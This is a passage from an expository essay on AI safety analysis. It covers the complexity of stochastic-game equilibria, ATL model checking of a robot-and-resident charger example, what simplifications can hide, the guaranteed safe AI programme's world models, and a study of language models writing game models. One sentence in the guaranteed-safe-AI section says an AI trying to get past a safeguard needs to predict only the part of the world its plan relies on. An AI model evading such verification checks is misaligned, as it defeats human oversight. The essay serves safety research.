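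*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that finding an approximate equilibrium of a stochastic game is PPAD-hard, even when there are only two players, they take turns, and the discount factor and permitted error are fixed constants. Deng and colleagues prove that the problem is also no harder than PPAD, which makes it PPAD-complete. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) extends this upper bound to exact equilibria for two players who take turns and see everything. With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, for which no polynomial-time method is known.

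Daskalakis and colleagues actually prove something stronger, about coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, the players follow a joint rule that may use a shared random signal, and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The robot and the resident could toss a coin each morning to decide who goes to the charger, for an average of 0.7 each. For one-round games, linear programming finds these equilibria quickly. In stochastic games, however, stationary ones are PPAD-hard to find. (For the version that has to hold from every state, this is proved outright. For the version that has to hold only on average over starting states, it rests on a conjecture.)

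The difficulty disappears if the joint rule can also depend on the date. The analyst picks a last day far enough ahead that discounting makes the rest negligible, solves that day's one-round game, and works backwards one day at a time. This method is useful if the real players have a calendar and a shared signal. An analyst who uses only stationary policies for simplicity may therefore be making the problem harder.

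Finding one equilibrium may not be enough to answer a safety question. In the charger game, the resident's POWER was 1 in one equilibrium and 0.4 in the other two, so an analyst who computed only one equilibrium could badly misjudge the resident's position.

### Verifying a property instead of solving the game

An analyst often doesn't need to know what the players will do, only whether some player or group can guarantee a particular outcome. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in a 2002 paper, is a language for such questions. The formula

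⟨⟨resident⟩⟩ F charged

means that the resident has a strategy that ensures her bicycle is charged sooner or later, whatever the robot does. The brackets contain the group that is trying to bring about the outcome, and F stands for "at some point in the future". The players' payoffs don't appear, so there is no equilibrium to choose.

In the original charger game the formula is false, because the robot could go every morning. Suppose instead that the robot goes only when its battery is empty, and that a charge lasts through the next morning. On a morning with an empty battery, the robot may still choose to stay at home. Everyone can see the battery level. While the bicycle is uncharged, the model has two states, "robot empty" and "robot full", and a third state is "charged". A model checker, a program that tests formulas against models, works backwards from the goal:

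1. It starts with the set of states where the goal already holds, which contains only "charged".
2. It adds any state from which the resident has an action that leads into the set whatever the robot does. It adds "robot full", because the robot must stay at home and she can go.
3. It repeats this until it finds nothing more to add. It does not add "robot empty". If she goes, the robot might go too, and they collide. If she stays, the robot might stay too, and nothing changes.

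So she can guarantee a charged bicycle only from "robot full". This standard is very strict, because a guarantee must hold even for a run of bad luck that has probability zero. If she tosses a coin each morning while the robot's battery is empty, there is a chance of one half that she and the robot make different choices. She then either charges the bicycle at once or leaves the robot with a full battery and can charge the bicycle the next morning. The probability that she succeeds within n mornings is at least 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, or 98.4 per cent within a week.

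PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, handles such probabilistic questions for stochastic games, including games with simultaneous moves. For example, an analyst can ask whether the resident can charge her bicycle within a week with probability at least 0.95, whatever the robot does.

Checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time if the model is explicit and the players see the whole state. The backward search looks at each transition, and it can't take more rounds than there are states. But the time is polynomial in the size of the model, and with ten players the model of the maze is still too large to check.

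If players see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen, the problem becomes undecidable in general. Restricting the players to strategies with a fixed amount of memory makes it decidable again, because a finite model then has only finitely many strategies to try. However, a "no" answer may then mean only that the group needs more memory.

### What each simplification can hide

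**Freezing a player** turns a two-player game into an MDP, as in the experiments with a frozen human. In the ten-player maze, freezing nine players reduces the number of joint actions from 9,765,625 to five, but all 8 × 10¹⁴ states remain because the frozen players still move. A frozen model also leaves out reactions that nobody has yet had a chance to observe, as in the example of the resident who gives way.

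**Assuming the worst** about the other players makes the game zero-sum, which is much easier to solve. With several opponents, the analyst has to treat them as a single adversary, because solving zero-sum games between three independent players is already PPAD-complete. This approach never misses a danger that the model contains, but it can hide the difference between good and bad systems. Suppose the specification is that the robot and the resident never collide. A robot that uses the charger only on odd days fails because the resident might turn up on an odd day, even though she would only hurt herself. A robot that uses it every day also fails, and only a robot that never uses it passes.

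**Merging states** shrinks the model. Suppose the resident is away for a month, and the robot, which goes to charge whenever its battery is empty, does so every other morning. An analyst merges "robot empty" and "robot full" into one state in which the robot goes with probability one half. In the merged model, a resident who comes back and goes every morning has a 99.2 per cent chance of charging her bicycle within a week. In the full model, if the robot's battery is empty when she returns, she never charges her bicycle, because they collide every morning and the robot's battery stays empty.

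Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, uses a warehouse example to show a gap in a learned model. A delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a rarely used shortcut, which its world model predicts to be safe. But the shortcut has forklifts, which the robot never met in training. Researchers can bound the error from merging states in a model by measuring how much those states differ in their transitions and rewards. Delgrange notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored state space, whereas a robot that is still learning keeps changing where it goes. He proposes updating the error estimates as the robot learns, and having the verifier mark routes like the shortcut as uncertified.

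**Replacing a crowd by its average** makes the difficulty of the analysis independent of the number of players. In a mean-field game, each player responds only to how the population is distributed over the states. The analyst assumes a distribution, solves an MDP for one representative player, and works out the distribution that would result if everyone acted that way. The analyst then repeats the process with an updated distribution until the assumed and resulting distributions match.

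For a real population of n players, the resulting policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/√n. This factor is 0.32 for ten players, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.03 for a thousand, and is multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. Garrido-Merchán observes that most research benchmarks have between two and 25 players, where the error bound guarantees practically nothing. The bound can be informative for traffic or electricity markets.

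The average also depends on what the crowd is trying to do. Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes one hour and another whose travel time, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers on it. Self-interested drivers all take the second road, because it never takes longer than the first, and every trip lasts an hour. A planner would split the traffic evenly, for an average of 45 minutes. An analyst who optimises the average as though one planner controlled the crowd would therefore predict a shorter average trip than self-interested drivers achieve.

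I think the assumption that players are interchangeable is the more serious problem for safety. Under that assumption, a model of a thousand residents who share a set of chargers would not show that one of them depends on a powered wheelchair. It would also leave out a small group acting together, or one company that controls a tenth of the chargers.

Bounding belief depth makes the analysis finite, but it can still take a lot of computation. If a player considers ten possible models of the other at each level, reasoning three levels down can mean solving a thousand problems at the lowest level alone. The bound also excludes players who reason more deeply. Since the predicted action in the charger example changed with each extra level, it is sensible to check one level deeper to test whether a conclusion depends on the bound.

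### World models in guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed safe AI programme depends heavily on the quality of its world models. They rank ways of making a world model from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where none is needed because the safety specification holds in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is level 1, causal models fully audited by human experts are level 3, and models formally verified against the laws of physics are level 4.

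A single system can combine several levels, and they expect to need weaker models for social behaviour than for sensors. They think an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence, which is one reason they propose checking the specification against a list of possible behaviours instead.

This is much like an ATL question with only the AI system inside the brackets. It has the advantages of assuming the worst, and the same drawback if the list is too broad. If the list is too narrow, the guarantee can fail for the same reasons as any fixed record of behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which would undermine a safety record based on a million trouble-free miles.

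Their examples represent people to different degrees. The world model for a self-driving car includes models of humans with preferences and objectives. A household robot's specification requires that no human comes to harm, but the world model they outline covers only home layouts, tasks and constraints on the robot. To judge whether the resident at the charger would be harmed, an analyst would have to add her to the model.

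Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a two-player game, as a source of safety specifications. The human and the AI share a goal that only the human knows, as in the off-switch game. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this approach requires assumptions about how a person's behaviour relates to her preferences.

The main objection they consider is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. They have three replies:

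- A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the verifier can take this into account.
- An AI system is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for that, it should also be possible to build an accurate world model.
- Every approach to safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The third reply is the strongest. The first helps with uncertainty the modeller has thought of, but less with a person or an action missing from the model. Attacking and defending differ more than the second implies. An AI system trying to get past a safeguard needs to predict only the part of the world its plan relies on, and nobody else has to be able to read its model. The analyst needs a readable model that covers every plan the system might choose.

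### Can language models write the models?

Building a world model by hand for every situation would take too long, so several researchers want language models to do it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them write probabilistic programs, which people could then read. Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model writes a program in PRISM's modelling language, a verifier reports inconsistencies and counterexamples, and the language model revises the program. This loop can catch a program that contradicts its specification, but it is less likely to catch one that leaves out the resident, because a program without her can still be consistent.

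Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested how well five language models turn descriptions of situations into partially observable stochastic games. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their definition of a game includes players, states, actions, transitions and observations but no reward functions, because the researchers wanted a neutral description that a separate planner could use. An analyst who needs the players' goals would have to add them.

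The scenarios included nine simple games with a hand-written reference model, eleven open-ended situations with conflicting interests, and fourteen situations in which cultural norms might matter. The researchers first checked whether each generated model ran and was internally consistent. For the games, they then matched players, states and actions to those in the reference, ignoring differences in names, and compared the first three transitions. The score combines how much of the reference the model reproduced with how much of the model had a counterpart in the reference, and a perfect match scores 1.

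| Type of scenario | Models that passed the consistency check |
|---|---|
| Games | 134 of 135 |
| Open-ended situations | 104 of 135 |
| Cultural situations | 125 of 140 |

The 134 working models of games scored only 0.37 on average, and 28 matched the reference exactly. The most common problem was extra structure. In one auction game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid levels that the description explicitly ruled out, and produced a model with 101 states. Results also varied between attempts. Each language model tried each game three times with an identical prompt, and all three attempts matched the reference in only four of the 45 cases.

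A low score doesn't prove that a model is wrong. The researchers tested their scoring method on simple hand-written models, and one scored only 0.68 because it divided events more finely than the reference did. The invented bids are a clearer failure because they change which strategies the players have.

For the open-ended situations, most of the language models instead left things out. Djaffal and colleagues divided the number of players in each generated model by the number the scenario required, capping the ratio at 1. The averages for the eleven scenarios ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, with an overall mean of about 0.53. This measure only counts players, so a generated model could score 1 and still include the wrong ones.

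Some models included players who had nothing to decide. In one comparison of these situations, all eleven of Claude Opus 5's working models gave at least one player a choice between actions, but only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's eleven did. The other ten each had at least two players, none of whom could affect what happened. In a model like that, every strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium, and no policy can harm anyone more than any other policy would. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's working models of the cultural situations contained a choice, perhaps partly because those scenarios used a different output format.

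A separate automatic check looked for features that each scenario should or shouldn't contain. All 135 models of games passed, including the ones with invented structure, so the check was not demanding. The researchers have designed a review by human annotators but haven't yet carried it out. They also haven't measured how the errors affect calculations of human power or plans based on these models.

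Naming a country in the prompt sometimes changed the resulting world model considerably. In one scenario, a robot in a human resources department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the prompt set this in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model with eight states in which the robot could go from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. For a Native American setting in the United States, it wrote a chain of 16 states. Each version is a single sample, so chance may account for some of the difference. But using a verifier to check how easily the robot could punish someone on an unproven claim would give different results for the two models.
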